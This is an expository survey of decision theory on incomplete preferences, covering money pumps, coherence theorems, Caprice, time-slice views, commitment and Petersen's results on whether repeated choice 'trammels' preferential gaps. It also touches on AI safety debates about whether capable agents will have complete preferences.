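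If two remedies work equally well, however, the need for a remedy does not favour completeness either. Gustafsson also concedes in his book that the conservative approach violates separability only if one takes it to be a requirement of rationality, which helps Thornley. An owner who makes a habit of taking B at the second choice does nothing there that Gustafsson would call irrational. He would still fault her for going on, since his principle of precaution applies even to an agent that is certain how it will break a tie, but she loses nothing by going on.

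Others have objected that the rule amounts to completeness. Once the owner has passed up the egg for the album, she treats the album as better than the egg less a dollar, as if part of her gap had closed. Thornley accepts this but replies that she will act as if she had no gaps only after turning down a wide enough range of options, which may take a very long time or never happen. In the meantime, her gaps can show in her behaviour. Suppose she chooses the egg over the album and later swaps the egg for the album, so she seems to have no strict preference between them. If she then refuses to give up the album for the egg plus a dollar, she isn't indifferent either.

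A more radical version of the objection treats the agent as a black box. If decision theory is only about behaviour, an agent counts as having complete preferences whenever its choices can be described as maximising a utility function. Thornley answers that this makes the theory too permissive to predict anything. Suppose an agent pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. It looks exploited if it cares about flavours, but it may be getting exactly what it wants if it cares about sequences of trades. Predicting that it will stop requires specifying what its preferences are about, and once that is specified, its choices can reveal gaps in its preferences as well as cycles.

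### Theorems, requirements and predictions

Thornley's title refers to a common claim in writing on AI safety that theorems show any agent that fails to maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. He examines the usual candidates and finds that none of them shows this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Leonard Savage, and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey derive a utility function from axioms, without reference to dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, and Richard Cox's theorem constrain an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences.

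The complete class theorem comes closest. By this theorem, a policy avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent with incomplete preferences must complete them. It also doesn't determine which of these distributions the agent uses.

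In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that all theorems have assumptions, and that an English summary can't list every one. He gave a small theorem of his own, that if an agent names a price for switching from any possible world to any other, and nobody can pump money from it, then its preferences are transitive. Shah acknowledged that this assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every pair of worlds. Thornley replied that the theorem rules out cycles but doesn't establish that the agent maximises expected utility. They eventually agreed that an agent that has complete preferences and avoids dominated strategies must be an expected-utility maximiser, but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made an error or had only left an assumption unstated. Oliver Habryka, another commenter, thought the title was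 plainly wrong. He compared it to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions don't always hold.

The result that Shah and Thornley agree on assumes complete preferences, so an agent with gaps in its preferences can't use it to work out how to fill them. This holds whichever author is right about the word "theorem".

The writers whom Thornley criticises predict that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences, whereas Gustafsson claims only that rationality requires them. A premise that supports his claim may give little support to the prediction. How often an agent faces money pumps matters a great deal for the prediction, but not for Gustafsson, who holds that being rational can't be a matter of luck. Separability, too, may be a sound principle of rationality that not every capable agent obeys, especially if an agent loses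 nothing by ignoring it.

Habryka pressed Thornley on the prediction, asking for a concrete example of a highly intelligent, powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Thornley answered that he was working on it. Jan Kulveit agreed with some of the criticism but remarked that no real agent has complete preferences, since every agent is bounded and using each bit of information takes resources. Habryka agreed, and added that no real agent is a perfect Bayesian either. If so, we can predict at most that capable agents will have nearly complete preferences, and the remaining gaps could be ones that rarely cause losses.

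Completeness also matters for the rest of the case for expected utility. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume it. If an agent is allowed to keep gaps in its preferences, those arguments don't apply to it as they stand, and we may need separate ones to show that it should satisfy those three conditions.

### When outcomes depend on chance

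Gambles let an agent with gaps go wrong in a single choice. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, discuss a case in which a fair coin decides what the agent gets:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | A | B |
| Sweetened gamble | B+ | A+ |

Stochastic dominance is the principle that one should prefer a gamble that offers the same chances of outcomes one prefers. It therefore favours the sweetened gamble, which offers A+ and B+ with the same chances as the original offers A and B. But however the coin lands, the agent will have no preference between the two gambles' outcomes, because it has a gap between A and B+ and another between B and A+. A rival principle, statewise maximality, therefore permits the agent not to prefer the sweetened gamble.

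Francis and Gustafsson side with stochastic dominance. In one of their examples, A is a career as a lawyer, B is a career as a poet and the sweetening is an extra dollar of salary. Law pays better and poetry is more fulfilling. Both gambles give the same chance of the fulfilling career, so they are equal on fulfilment, and the sweetened gamble is better on pay. The sweetened gamble is therefore better in one respect the agent cares about and no worse in the other, even though the agent cannot rank the careers.

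They also give a formal argument. Let A be an apple, B an orange and C some poison, which is worse than either fruit in every respect. They assume that the agent doesn't care whether it gets the apple on heads and the poison on tails or the other way round, and likewise for the orange and the poison. Now consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
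|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A | B | C |
| G₂ | C | B | A |
| G₃ | B | C | A |
| G₄ | B | A | C |

Each gamble differs from the next only by swapping a fruit with the poison. The sure-thing principle requires the agent to ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome, so it must be indifferent between neighbours in the list. By transitivity, it is indifferent between G₁ and G₄. Those two gambles have the same outcome in state 3 and differ only by swapping the apple and the orange, so the agent is indifferent to which way round it gets them. In the original case, it is therefore indifferent between the plain gamble and one that yields B on heads and A on tails. The sweetened gamble is better than the second gamble however the coin lands, so by transitivity it is also better than the plain gamble.

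Francis and Gustafsson show that preferences become cyclic if a defender of gaps instead compares gambles only by the states in which one outcome is preferred, treating all others as neutral. Over three equally likely states, let the first gamble yield A+, B and A, the second A, A+ and B, and the third B, A and A+. An agent following this rule would prefer the first to the second because of state 1, the second to the third because of state 2, and the third to the first because of state 3, with a gap in every other state. Francis and Gustafsson note that money pumps against cycles need fewer assumptions than money pumps against gaps, so exploitation is a better reason to give up this rule than to close the gaps.

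None of this determines whether the apple is better than the orange, as Francis and Gustafsson emphasise. Stochastic dominance excludes some rankings of gambles that Szpilrajn's theorem would allow. But every expected-utility completion already satisfies stochastic dominance, because it gives A+ a higher utility than A and B+ a higher utility than B, wherever it places A relative to B.

Another of their examples shows how an agent can rank gambles without ranking their outcomes. She can take a job with $160,000 a year and 35 days of vacation, or toss a coin between a job with $100,000 and 55 days and one with $200,000 and 5 days. The coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so if she values money and vacation linearly, she will prefer the sure job. Suppose the value she places on a vacation day ranges from $1,000 to $4,000. At $1,000 she would prefer the $200,000 job to the sure one, and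 at $4,000 she would prefer the job with 55 days. The sure job is better than the coin toss at every value in the range, but which of the three jobs is best depends on the value.

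## How earlier choices can bind later ones

Thornley's rule protects the owner of the egg by making her later choices depend on what she has already turned down. Other philosophers and economists have proposed similar rules, in which an agent's unforced choice limits what it may choose afterwards. Under such rules, the order of the offers may determine which completion the agent appears to have.

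### One ranking for the whole sequence

In *Decision making with imprecise probabilities*, Brian Weatherson considers agents whose beliefs are best represented by a set of probability functions, so that they have no single expected value for a gamble. His rule for such agents, Caprice, also works for an agent with a set of utility functions. In *Decision making under indeterminacy*, Williams (2013) explains Caprice as a rule about whole sequences of choices, on which a sequence is permissible if at least one member of the agent's set ranks it as optimal. The agent can follow any member in a one-off choice, but over several choices it must act throughout as a single member would recommend.

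Williams applies the rule to a man called Alpha, who cares only about himself. Alpha is about to enter a machine, and it will be indeterminate whether the person who comes out, Omega, is still him. He can pay $100 now for Omega to receive thousands. The investment is excellent if Omega is Alpha and a waste if he isn't. Alpha cannot average the two rankings, so he may either invest or decline.

Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers him $50 to cancel the contract. Accepting would leave Alpha with an overall loss of $50 and Omega with nothing. Yet if Omega is someone else, Alpha gains $50 by cancelling once he has invested. One of his rankings favors investing and the other favors cancelling, but neither favors doing both, so Caprice forbids the combination.

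A perfect planner could pick one ranking at the start and work out what to do in every contingency. Williams thinks real agents can't do this, so he gives a version of Caprice that works one step at a time. The agent keeps a list of its rankings, which he calls a score. Whenever it acts, it removes the rankings on which that act was not optimal, and from then on it chooses only acts that are optimal on at least one remaining ranking.

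### The same offers in a different order

An illustration with invented numbers shows how such a rule can make the order of offers matter. An agent values two goods, x and y. It puts a weight w on each unit of x and 1 − w on each unit of y, and w can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. As with Grace's creature, its strict preferences are those that hold at every weight in the range. It will receive two offers:

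- **Offer P:** 55 units of x or 45 units of y.
- **Offer Q:** 40 units of x or 60 units of y.

At P, x scores 55w and y scores 45(1 − w), so x is better when w is above 0.45. At Q, x scores 40w and y scores 60(1 − w), so x is better when w is above 0.6. There are four possible results:

| Choice at P | Choice at Q | Result | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | x | 95 x, 0 y | w is above 0.6 |
| x | y | 55 x, 60 y | w is between 0.45 and 0.6 |
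| y | y | 0 x, 105 y | w is below 0.45 |
| y | x | 40 x, 45 y | never |

Only the last result is dominated, because 55 x and 60 y contains more of both goods. Caprice forbids only that result. The agent still needs a way to choose among the rest, so suppose it breaks ties with the midpoint of the weights still consistent with its earlier choices.

If P comes first, the agent uses a weight of 0.5 there, the midpoint of 0.2 and 0.8. At that weight x scores 27.5 and y scores 22.5, so the agent takes x and keeps only the weights above 0.45. At Q, the agent uses 0.625, the midpoint of 0.45 and 0.8. At that weight x scores 25 and y scores 22.5, so the agent takes x again and keeps only the weights above 0.6.

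If Q comes first, the agent again starts at 0.5, where Q's x scores 20 and its y scores 30. It takes y and keeps only the weights below 0.6. The new midpoint is 0.4, where P's x scores 22 and its y scores 27. The agent takes y again and keeps only the weights below 0.45.

The same agent, with the same offers and the same rule, ends up with 95 units of x in one case and 105 units of y in the other. No completion is still open to it in both cases, since no weight is both above 0.6 and below 0.45. If someone later offers it a choice between one unit of x and one of y, it will take x in the first case and y in the second.

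The need to avoid a dominated result played no part in this. It would have limited the agent only after taking y at P, which would have ruled out x at Q, or after taking x at Q, which would have ruled out y at P. Neither happened, so both options were still safe at every step and the tie-break made every choice. Other tie-breaks give other results, all of them undominated:

| Weight used to break ties | P first | Q first |
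|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the remaining weights | 95 x | 105 y |
| Midpoint of the original range | 55 x, 60 y | 55 x, 60 y |
| Lowest remaining weight | 105 y | 105 y |
| Highest remaining weight | 95 x | 95 x |

Even the midpoint depends on how one measures the weights. Suppose the agent uses exchange rates, as Grace's creature does with its red and blue balls. The range from 0.2 to 0.8 means that a unit of x is worth between 0.25 and 4 units of y. The midpoint of those rates is 2.125, which corresponds to w = 0.68, and the agent takes x twice in either order. If the agent instead measures how many units of x a unit of y is worth, the range is again 0.25 to 4, but the midpoint corresponds to w = 0.32 and the agent takes y twice.

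### Breaking ties at random

Williams supplements Caprice with a rule he calls Randomize, under which an agent chooses each option with a probability equal to the share of the agent's remaining rankings that recommend it. Suppose the weights in the example count equally. If P comes first, the agent takes x with probability 7/12, and if it does, it takes x again at Q with probability 4/7, so it ends up with 95 units of x a third of the time. If Q comes first, it takes x with probability 1/3 and must then take x at P, so the chance of 95 units of x is again a third. The chances of the other two permitted results don't depend on the order either. This is because, as Williams shows, choosing step by step in this way gives the same probabilities as drawing one ranking at random at the start and sticking to it.

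A rule that makes past choices binding doesn't necessarily make the order of offers matter overall. If the agent breaks ties at random, many copies of it would end up with the same spread of completions whichever offer came first, and chance would determine which completion each copy got.

The order can still strongly affect what a particular agent does next. In another of Williams's examples, someone classifies a series of 99 colour patches that run gradually from red to orange. There are 100 places to draw the line, and each counts equally. Shown the 91st patch on its own, she calls it red with a probability of only 9/100. But if she starts at the red end and has called the first 90 patches red, she calls the 91st red with a probability of 9/10. If she starts at the orange end and reaches the third patch without calling anything red, she will probably say that it isn't red either. Few people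 would get that far in either direction, which is why the overall chances stay the same. Williams notes that the model may not fit real people in one way, because once they switch to "not red", they may go back and reclassify the last few patches, which the model forbids.

Random tie-breaking can also leave an agent worse off if the agent foresees it. In a puzzle that Williams credits to the philosopher Adam Elga, Alpha can invest, decline, or take a few dollars to make the same decision five minutes later. Investing is worth 100 to him if Omega is Alpha and −100 if not, declining is worth 10 in the first case and −90 in the second, and the payment for waiting adds 1. If Alpha expects to pick at random later, with an even chance of each, waiting is worth 56 if Omega is Alpha and −94 if not. Investing now is better than waiting in the first case, and declining now is better in the second,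 so neither ranking puts waiting first. But whichever choice he makes now, he could have waited, made the same choice and been better off by 1.

Alpha can avoid this loss by deciding now how he will choose after waiting. Williams has some sympathy with this answer but thinks it doesn't generalise, because in more complicated versions Alpha would have to plan for any number of remote possibilities. Where it works, it gives Alpha a reason to settle on a ranking early but not to prefer one ranking over the other, since waiting adds 1 to both investing and declining.

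### What Caprice rules out besides losses

In the example of offers P and Q, Caprice forbids exactly what an agent must avoid to escape a dominated result. In other cases it forbids more. Suppose the agent with weights from 0.2 to 0.8 can take 45 units of each good, or go on to choose between 100 units of x and 100 units of y. Taking 45 of each scores 45 at every weight. The 100 units of x score higher when w is above 0.45, and the 100 units of y score higher when w is below 0.55. At least one of these options is therefore better at every weight, so Caprice requires the agent to go on.

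But the agent doesn't strictly prefer either alternative to the mixed collection, because the 100 units of x score only 20 at w = 0.2 and the 100 units of y score only 20 at w = 0.8. Stopping is therefore not a dominated strategy, unless the agent can commit to a fair coin toss between the two large prizes, which scores 50 at every weight. So pressure against dominated strategies doesn't always push an agent to choose as if it had a single weight, let alone a particular one.

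### Keeping what one has

A past choice can also affect later ones by changing what the agent owns. People often refuse to swap something they have for something else, and would also have refused the reverse swap had they started with the other item. Economists call this status quo maintenance. Behavioural economists usually explain it by letting preferences change with possessions, so that a person who acquires a mug counts as a different agent afterwards. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this makes it impossible to judge whether a decision leaves someone better or worse off, and makes many claims about preferences untestable. He shows that unchanging preferences can explain the same behaviour if they are incomplete.

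Suppose someone sees a series of items one at a time and swaps what she has only for something she strictly prefers. If she sees the album, then the egg, then the egg plus a dollar, she keeps the album throughout. If she sees the egg, then the album, then the egg plus a dollar, she ends up with the egg and the dollar. The order determines what she ends up with, but her preferences don't change. If a fire destroyed the egg and her insurer replaced it with the album, she would be just as unwilling to swap the album for the egg as she had been to swap the egg for the album.

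If her strict preferences are transitive, she never ends up with something worse than an item she passed over. She swaps only for something she prefers, so if she preferred the passed-over item to what she ends up with, she would also have preferred it to what she had when it was offered, and would have taken it. This holds only if she is offered every item whatever she chooses. The owner was not, and missed out on a dollar by declining the album.

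Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, uses sequences of trades to define the difference between indifference and a gap in preferences. An agent that trades freely among options it is indifferent between never ends up with something inferior, but one that trades freely across gaps may.

Mandler does not regard gaps in a person's preferences as a defect. In *Economics without Preferences*, he argues that when goods provide different kinds of benefit, rather than different amounts of the same one, people can be of several minds about a trade-off without being irrational. Someone who sticks with what she has can avoid many losses without ever making up her mind.

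### Two bets that nobody should refuse

A separate question is whether an agent has any reason to let its past choices constrain it. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, tests the idea with two bets on a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Under Bet A, you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 otherwise. Under Bet B, you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 otherwise. You know you will hear about B immediately after deciding on A, you won't learn anything about H in between, and you care only about money. Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so Elga thinks it is irrational to refuse both.

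An agent with an exact probability for H will never prefer to refuse both Bet A and Bet B, because A is worth refusing only if that probability is at least 60%, and B only if it is at most 40%. But if an agent's probability for H is indeterminate between 10% and 80%, each bet looks optional, so the agent seems free to refuse A and then B.

Elga looks for a rule that forbids this while still letting the agent accept or refuse Bet B when it comes alone. One candidate is to use the midpoint, 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45 to the agent. Elga replies that if the evidence is too vague to support an exact probability, it would be strange if the same evidence supported an exact price.

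Another candidate works like Williams's score, except that it changes what the agent believes. If the agent refuses Bet A, its probability for H narrows to between 60% and 80%, and it will then want Bet B. Elga objects that this makes opinions change without evidence. Someone unsure about the weather would become confident of rain just by putting on a poncho, or confident of sunshine just by putting on a suede jacket.

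The agent could instead keep its beliefs and plan to accept B when it refuses A. In Elga's example, Sally cares only about money. In one situation she has refused A and is now considering B, and in another she was only ever offered B. Accepting B would have the same consequences in both situations, and so would refusing it, so Elga thinks rationality can't require her to accept B in just one of them. He suggests that telling her not to break her plans is no more persuasive than telling her not to break mirrors. He makes the same objection to rules that assess whole sequences, including one he adapts from Caprice and a similar proposal by Hare.

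Elga concludes that a perfectly rational agent has exact probabilities, but adds that the same evidence may permit more than one exact probability function. So even if his argument succeeds, it doesn't determine which function the agent should have.

His objection to narrowing is much weaker when the gap is in what an agent values. A belief about rain should respond to the weather, and choosing a jacket gives the agent no evidence about the weather. If the egg's owner has an assertive gap, there is no evidence about the album's true weight for her to ignore. The argument about Sally doesn't apply to her either if her choice changes her values, because she would then care about different things in the two situations. It is harder to explain why choosing the album should make her value it more.

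### The time-slice view

Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss draw a different lesson from cases like Sally's. On their time-slice view, what rationality requires of someone at a given moment depends on her mental states at that moment, not on what she did or thought before. Her past self has no more authority over her than another person does. If one stranger refuses Bet A and another refuses Bet B, together they pass up $5, but both may be rational. On this view, the same can be true of Sally on Monday and Sally on Tuesday.

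Moss's account of how to act on indeterminate beliefs fits this picture. According to Lennertz's *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, she suggests that an agent facing such a decision must identify with one exact degree of belief. If nothing ties the agent to that degree, it may identify with a different one next time. Lennertz notes that Moss gives few details of what identifying involves, and tries to supply them. Seamus Bradley raises a more basic objection in *A counterexample to three imprecise decision theories*. He argues that when choices are spread over time, Moss's rule, like those of Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud, cannot easily account for a preference for known chances over unknown ones. Many people have this preference, and it is among the reasons for allowing indeterminate beliefs at all.

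If the time-slice view is right, the owner of the egg can permissibly go on to take the egg less a dollar and end up worse off by her own standards. She can remember her earlier choice and use it to predict what she will do next, but it doesn't oblige her to do anything. The view therefore removes one reason to expect an agent's history to settle its preferences. But it doesn't remove the pressure, because an agent that refuses both bets loses $5 to competition whether or not each refusal was reasonable.

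### Choosing without resolving the conflict

Isaac Levi accepts what Elga finds absurd. In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985), he rejects the "strict Bayesian" view that a rational agent must recognise a single probability function whenever it calculates expected utilities. As Elga explains, Levi holds that an agent that acts on one function in one decision need not act on the same function in another, and that requiring this would make judgment too rigid over time. Similarly, Levi holds that people often have to choose before they have resolved a conflict between values, and that choosing doesn't resolve it.

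In the example of P and Q, an agent of this kind still has weights from 0.2 to 0.8 after taking x. If it always uses the midpoint of that range to break ties, it ends up with 55 x and 60 y in either order. But if it picks a random weight from the range separately for each offer, it takes y at P with probability 5/12 and x at Q with probability 1/3, so it has a 5/36 chance (about 14%) of ending up with the dominated result. Treating past choices as binding would remove that risk, but would also let an early choice restrict later ones.

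One can accept such a restriction without thinking that the choice made anything better. Broome (2001) argues in *Are Intentions Reasons?* that intending to do something gives a person no reason to do it. If it did, a decision could make a previously unjustified act mandatory. Intentions instead require consistency. Someone who intends an end must also intend the means she believes necessary, but this doesn't show that she should pursue the end. If the owner of the egg gives it up because she intends to have the album, she would be inconsistent if she kept that intention and chose the egg less a dollar. But her intention doesn't make the album any better, and she could also become consistent by giving up the intention.

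Williams draws a related distinction between two interpretations of his score. On the bookkeeping interpretation, the agent remains undecided and keeps the score only so that its choices don't conflict. On the interpretation he calls mind-making, the agent forms a judgment when it has to act, although the basis for that judgment is arbitrary.

An agent whose weights have changed and a bookkeeper, which only keeps its choices consistent with its record, can look identical while the record lasts. Suppose an agent received P first and took x twice. If someone erases its record and repeats the offers with Q first, a bookkeeper will start again from the full range of weights and take y twice. An agent whose weights have moved above 0.6 will take x twice again, because it has acquired a preference. The bookkeeper would also not object to someone erasing the record between offers, provided it couldn't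 lose anything as a result.

### Commitment as a source of reasons

Ruth Chang offers an account of how an earlier choice could legitimately affect later ones. In her *Introduction* to a collection on incommensurable values, she asks whether a choice between two incommensurable options can ever be justified. In later work she argues that two options may not be equally good even though neither is better. A person can then create a reason for one of them by committing to it. Suppose the student from the start of this discussion commits herself to music. She now has more reason to become a musician than to study law, and she can turn down a small scholarship from the law school for that reason, without appealing to consistency with an earlier decision.

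Chang thinks a person can create a reason to do something by committing to it, which looks like what Broome says a decision cannot do. Chang limits this power to cases in which the person's other reasons don't settle what to do, so nobody could justify a cruel act merely by committing to it. This limit answers the worry about making unjustified acts mandatory, but a critic can still ask how wanting to have a reason could produce one, even in those cases.

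If Chang is right, a person can close an assertive gap for a reason that she supplies herself. The student could equally well have committed herself to law. Chang also distinguishes committing to an option from drifting into it. An agent that takes y twice because Q came first and the midpoint happened to fall below 0.45 has only drifted, and it has no more reason to want y than it had before.

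## Whether repeated choice closes the gaps

Caprice protects an agent from exploitation, but it sometimes forbids harmless choices. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen proposes a less restrictive rule and considers whether an agent that follows it through a long series of choices will end up acting as if its preferences had no gaps.

### A rule for choosing among plans

Petersen builds on a rule of Bradley's called Strong Maximality. Under ordinary maximality, an agent discards every option that it strictly disprefers to another available one. Under Bradley's rule, the agent also discards any option it considers equal to one it has already discarded, and repeats this until it can discard no more. The extra step matters only when preferences aren't transitive. The teacher in Bradley's example would discard Bob because she ranks Ann above him, and then Carol because she ranks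 Carol equal to Bob.

Petersen applies this to plans. A plan specifies what the agent will do at every point it might reach, including after each possible result of a chance event. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, or DSM, a plan is permissible at a given point if it meets two conditions:

- **(a)** It is strongly maximal among the plans available at that point.
- **(b)** No other plan that meets (a) was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

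The souring tree shows that "more choiceworthy" can't simply mean "preferred". Once the owner has passed up the egg (A), she must choose between the album (B) and the egg less a dollar (A-). Both meet condition (a), because she has no preference between them. But at the start, B was acceptable and A- was not, because A was better than A-. So condition (b) excludes A-, even though she doesn't prefer B to it. Petersen describes this condition as a partial tie-break. It applies only to plans that the agent's current preferences already allow, so it never makes the agent act against them.

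Here DSM gives the same result as Thornley's rule. It requires more in the sweetening tree, because the owner compares whole plans. Taking A is worse than going on and taking A+, so she must go on, but may then take either A+ or B. In Gustafsson's four-offer sequence, the possible results are A-, A--, B, B- and A, and the comparison rules out all but A and B.

DSM makes an agent's options depend on what it could have had earlier, so it violates Gustafsson's separability premise, as Thornley's rule does. Petersen also uses a narrower notion of force, counting a pump as non-forcing if it has to pass through a point where the agent's preferences leave several options acceptable. Gustafsson's four-offer pump passes through such points, and it compels the loss only given Gustafsson's principle of precaution.

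### What the rule guarantees

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing money pump works on it, and opportunistic if no non-forcing pump works on it either, so that it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain. Even an agent that looks no further than the next step is unexploitable when nothing depends on chance, provided it follows Strong Maximality and its preferences are Suzumura consistent (Proposition 1). Opportunism requires foresight, and since decision theorists disagree about how an agent should use it, Petersen gives results for three kinds of agent.

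A **naive chooser** looks ahead at every step, sets off on any plan that DSM permits, and is free to reconsider at the next step. If it knows the tree and nothing depends on chance, reconsidering does no harm. Any plan it now finds acceptable will stay acceptable while it remains on that path, and any plan it later finds acceptable was acceptable at the start (Proposition 2). It can therefore reach every strongly maximal result and no others. The same consistency holds with chance events (Proposition 3) if three conditions are met:

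- The agent values a plan by weighting what it would do after each event by the probability of that event.
- Its preferences between plans stay the same as it moves through the tree.
- The probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

A **sophisticated chooser** predicts its own later choices and reasons backwards from them. This method fails at a tie or a gap, because there is no single best option for the agent to predict it will choose. Petersen adopts a solution from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which the agent splits the problem into one version for each acceptable choice, solves each version, and follows the solution it likes best. With Strong Maximality alone, this doesn't guarantee opportunism (Proposition 4), because the agent compares options locally, and two options that are both acceptable in a small set need not both be acceptable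 in a larger one. With DSM, the agent always reaches a strongly maximal result under certainty (Proposition 5). Under uncertainty, its later judgments agree with its earlier ones even if the third condition fails (Proposition 6). This result covers puzzles in which someone predicts the agent's choice and acts on the prediction before the agent chooses.

A **resolute chooser** picks a plan at the start and carries it out regardless of what it would later prefer. Petersen gives no formal derivation for this case because such an agent, by definition, never carries out a plan it earlier thought worse than another.

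Petersen assumes exact probabilities throughout, so the gaps concern only what the agent values. If the agent's preferences are also transitive and it knows the tree, a result is strongly maximal exactly when the agent prefers no other available result to it. DSM then permits all and only these results. A looser rule would permit some losses, and a stricter one would forbid something harmless. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, his later paper *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom* characterises the most permissive preference-based rule of its kind for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences. Avoiding losses gives an agent no reason to narrow its options further than such a rule does.

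### When the agent knows what is coming

An agent that is safe from losses might still, after enough varied choices, behave just like one with complete preferences. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern. His answer depends on what the agent knows about the choices ahead:

| What the agent knows | Choices only | Choices and chance events |
|---|---|---|
| It knows the tree, or has probabilities for the possible trees | No trammelling, by a conceptual argument | No trammelling, by the same argument |
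| The tree grows unexpectedly but adds no new results | No trammelling (Proposition 7) | Not covered |
| The tree grows unexpectedly and adds new results | Some trammelling, within a bound (Propositions 8 and 9) | Not covered |

Petersen and Eric Chen argue on conceptual grounds that an agent with a gap between A and B can choose A without committing itself to choosing A whenever the two come up again. If the agent knew about the later choices, its decision tree included them from the start, along with plans leading to either result. All of those plans were permissible, and carrying one out doesn't make it mandatory.

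The souring tree looks more troublesome. Once the owner has gone on, we can predict that she will take B rather than A-, just as if she had adopted a completion that ranks B above A-. Petersen and Chen accept the prediction but deny that going on closed a gap in her preferences. They argue that A- was never a permissible result, so she is no more constrained than she was at the start. They liken her to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can tell where it will end up, but it chose its direction arbitrarily and is now only carrying out its plan.

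When an agent finishes one decision tree and then meets another, Petersen treats the second as a continuation of the first. If the agent gave that continuation some probability, its plan already covered it. If the agent had never considered it, the conceptual argument doesn't apply, because the agent had no plan for what it now faces.

### When the tree grows unexpectedly

Sometimes the new choices lead only to results that were already available. For example, an agent might take A and then discover that it can still switch to B. By Proposition 7, its choice remains arbitrary in such cases as long as the tree contains no chance events, because a result that was acceptable among all the original ones is still acceptable among those that remain.

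Someone with a gap in her preferences between the egg and the album may take the egg, then regret it when she learns that she could have traded the album for the egg plus a dollar. But a person who was indifferent between the two could have made the same mistake, so Petersen blames it on ignorance rather than on the gap.

He has to assume transitivity here, as Bradley's example of a teacher shows. The teacher can give a prize to Ann or Carol, and picks Carol. She then discovers that she could transfer the prize to Bob, but no longer to Ann. Of the three students, only Ann is strongly maximal, and it is too late to choose her. A teacher whose preferences were any completion of these would have chosen Ann at the start. If an agent's preferences are transitive, it never chooses arbitrarily between two options that all completions of its preferences rank the same way.

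Trammelling occurs when an unexpected option is worse than something the agent has passed up. Petersen extends DSM to such cases with a rule he calls Global-DSM, under which an agent never picks something if it knew that it could have had something better before. Suppose the owner first chooses between the egg and the album, with no idea that anything will follow, and then gets a surprise offer:

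| First choice | Surprise offer | What Global-DSM permits |
|---|---|---|
| Album | Swap it for the egg less a dollar | Keep the album |
| Album | Swap it for the egg plus a dollar | Keep or swap |
| Egg | Swap it for the album less a dollar | Keep the egg |
| Egg | Swap it for the album plus a dollar | Keep or swap |

In the first and third rows, she must keep what she has even though she has no preference between it and what she is offered. In the other two rows, her choice is still arbitrary. This agrees with Proposition 8: if preferences are transitive and the tree contains no chance events, choice remains arbitrary whenever the available results are mutually unranked and none is worse than any other result in the tree.

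Petersen groups results into comparability classes, so that the agent can compare any two results in the same class but no two from different classes. If the gap between the egg and the album survives every change on offer, the versions of the egg form one class and the versions of the album another. By Proposition 9, however the tree grows, the choice is sure to remain arbitrary between at least as many results as there are classes. These are the best results in each class, here the best egg and the best album. By a corollary, whenever several of them are available together, the agent may take any of them.

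With two classes, then, at least one gap never closes, but it may be the only one guaranteed to stay open. Petersen calls this an upper bound on trammelling, although he proves a minimum number of results that stay open. In the abstract of an Oxford talk, *Dynamic Consistency with Preferential Gaps*, Petersen (2024) instead describes a bound on how far a complete preference relation can rationalise the behaviour of agents with such gaps.

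Her first choice determines whether she must refuse the egg less a dollar or the album less a dollar. We could infer little from either refusal about which good she would favour overall, since a completion that ranked the plain egg and the plain album equally would lead her to refuse both of these options.

### Gaps that a large bonus would close

Proposition 9 requires comparability to be transitive, meaning that if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can also compare X with Z. Many ordinary gaps don't meet this condition. The owner of the egg can compare the plain egg with the egg plus a million dollars, and presumably the egg plus a million dollars with the album, but she can't compare the plain egg with the album. Her options fall into separate comparability classes only if no bonus, however large, would make her prefer one good to the other.

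Grace's creature, with its weights from 10 to 15, also has a gap of limited width. Suppose the creature owns a red ball and turns down a surprise offer of fourteen blue balls. Global-DSM then stops it from accepting thirteen, although it would still be free to accept or refuse fifteen. If it turns down fifteen as well, it must refuse every smaller offer for that ball. Surprise offers can therefore close almost the whole gap for selling the ball, and how many blue balls the creature will accept depends on the best offer it has refused. Proposition 9 doesn't protect the gap, because chains of comparisons connect all the creature's collections. Grouping connected collections would produce a single class, and a guarantee that one result stays open doesn't guarantee a gap. Proposition 8 still applies, but only to offers that are no worse than anything the creature has missed.

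Petersen doesn't analyse trees that grow unexpectedly and also contain chance events, though he suspects they wouldn't change his main conclusions. He also gives no full account of choice by agents unaware of some possibilities, and he says the literature lacks one even for agents with complete preferences. For readers who doubt the conceptual argument about known trees, he points out that the formal results carry over. Wherever Global-DSM leaves a choice arbitrary after unexpected growth, DSM also leaves it arbitrary when the agent knew the tree all along.

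### Has the completion only moved to the start?

Wentworth objected in a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that the conceptual argument only "frontloads" the trammelling. On his reading, a DSM agent somehow picks one of many permissible plans at the outset, then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Being unable to predict which complete preferences these will be doesn't mean there won't be any. He says the same reasoning would let someone admit that an agent's preferences become complete over time, yet deny that this is trammelling merely because nobody can predict the result.

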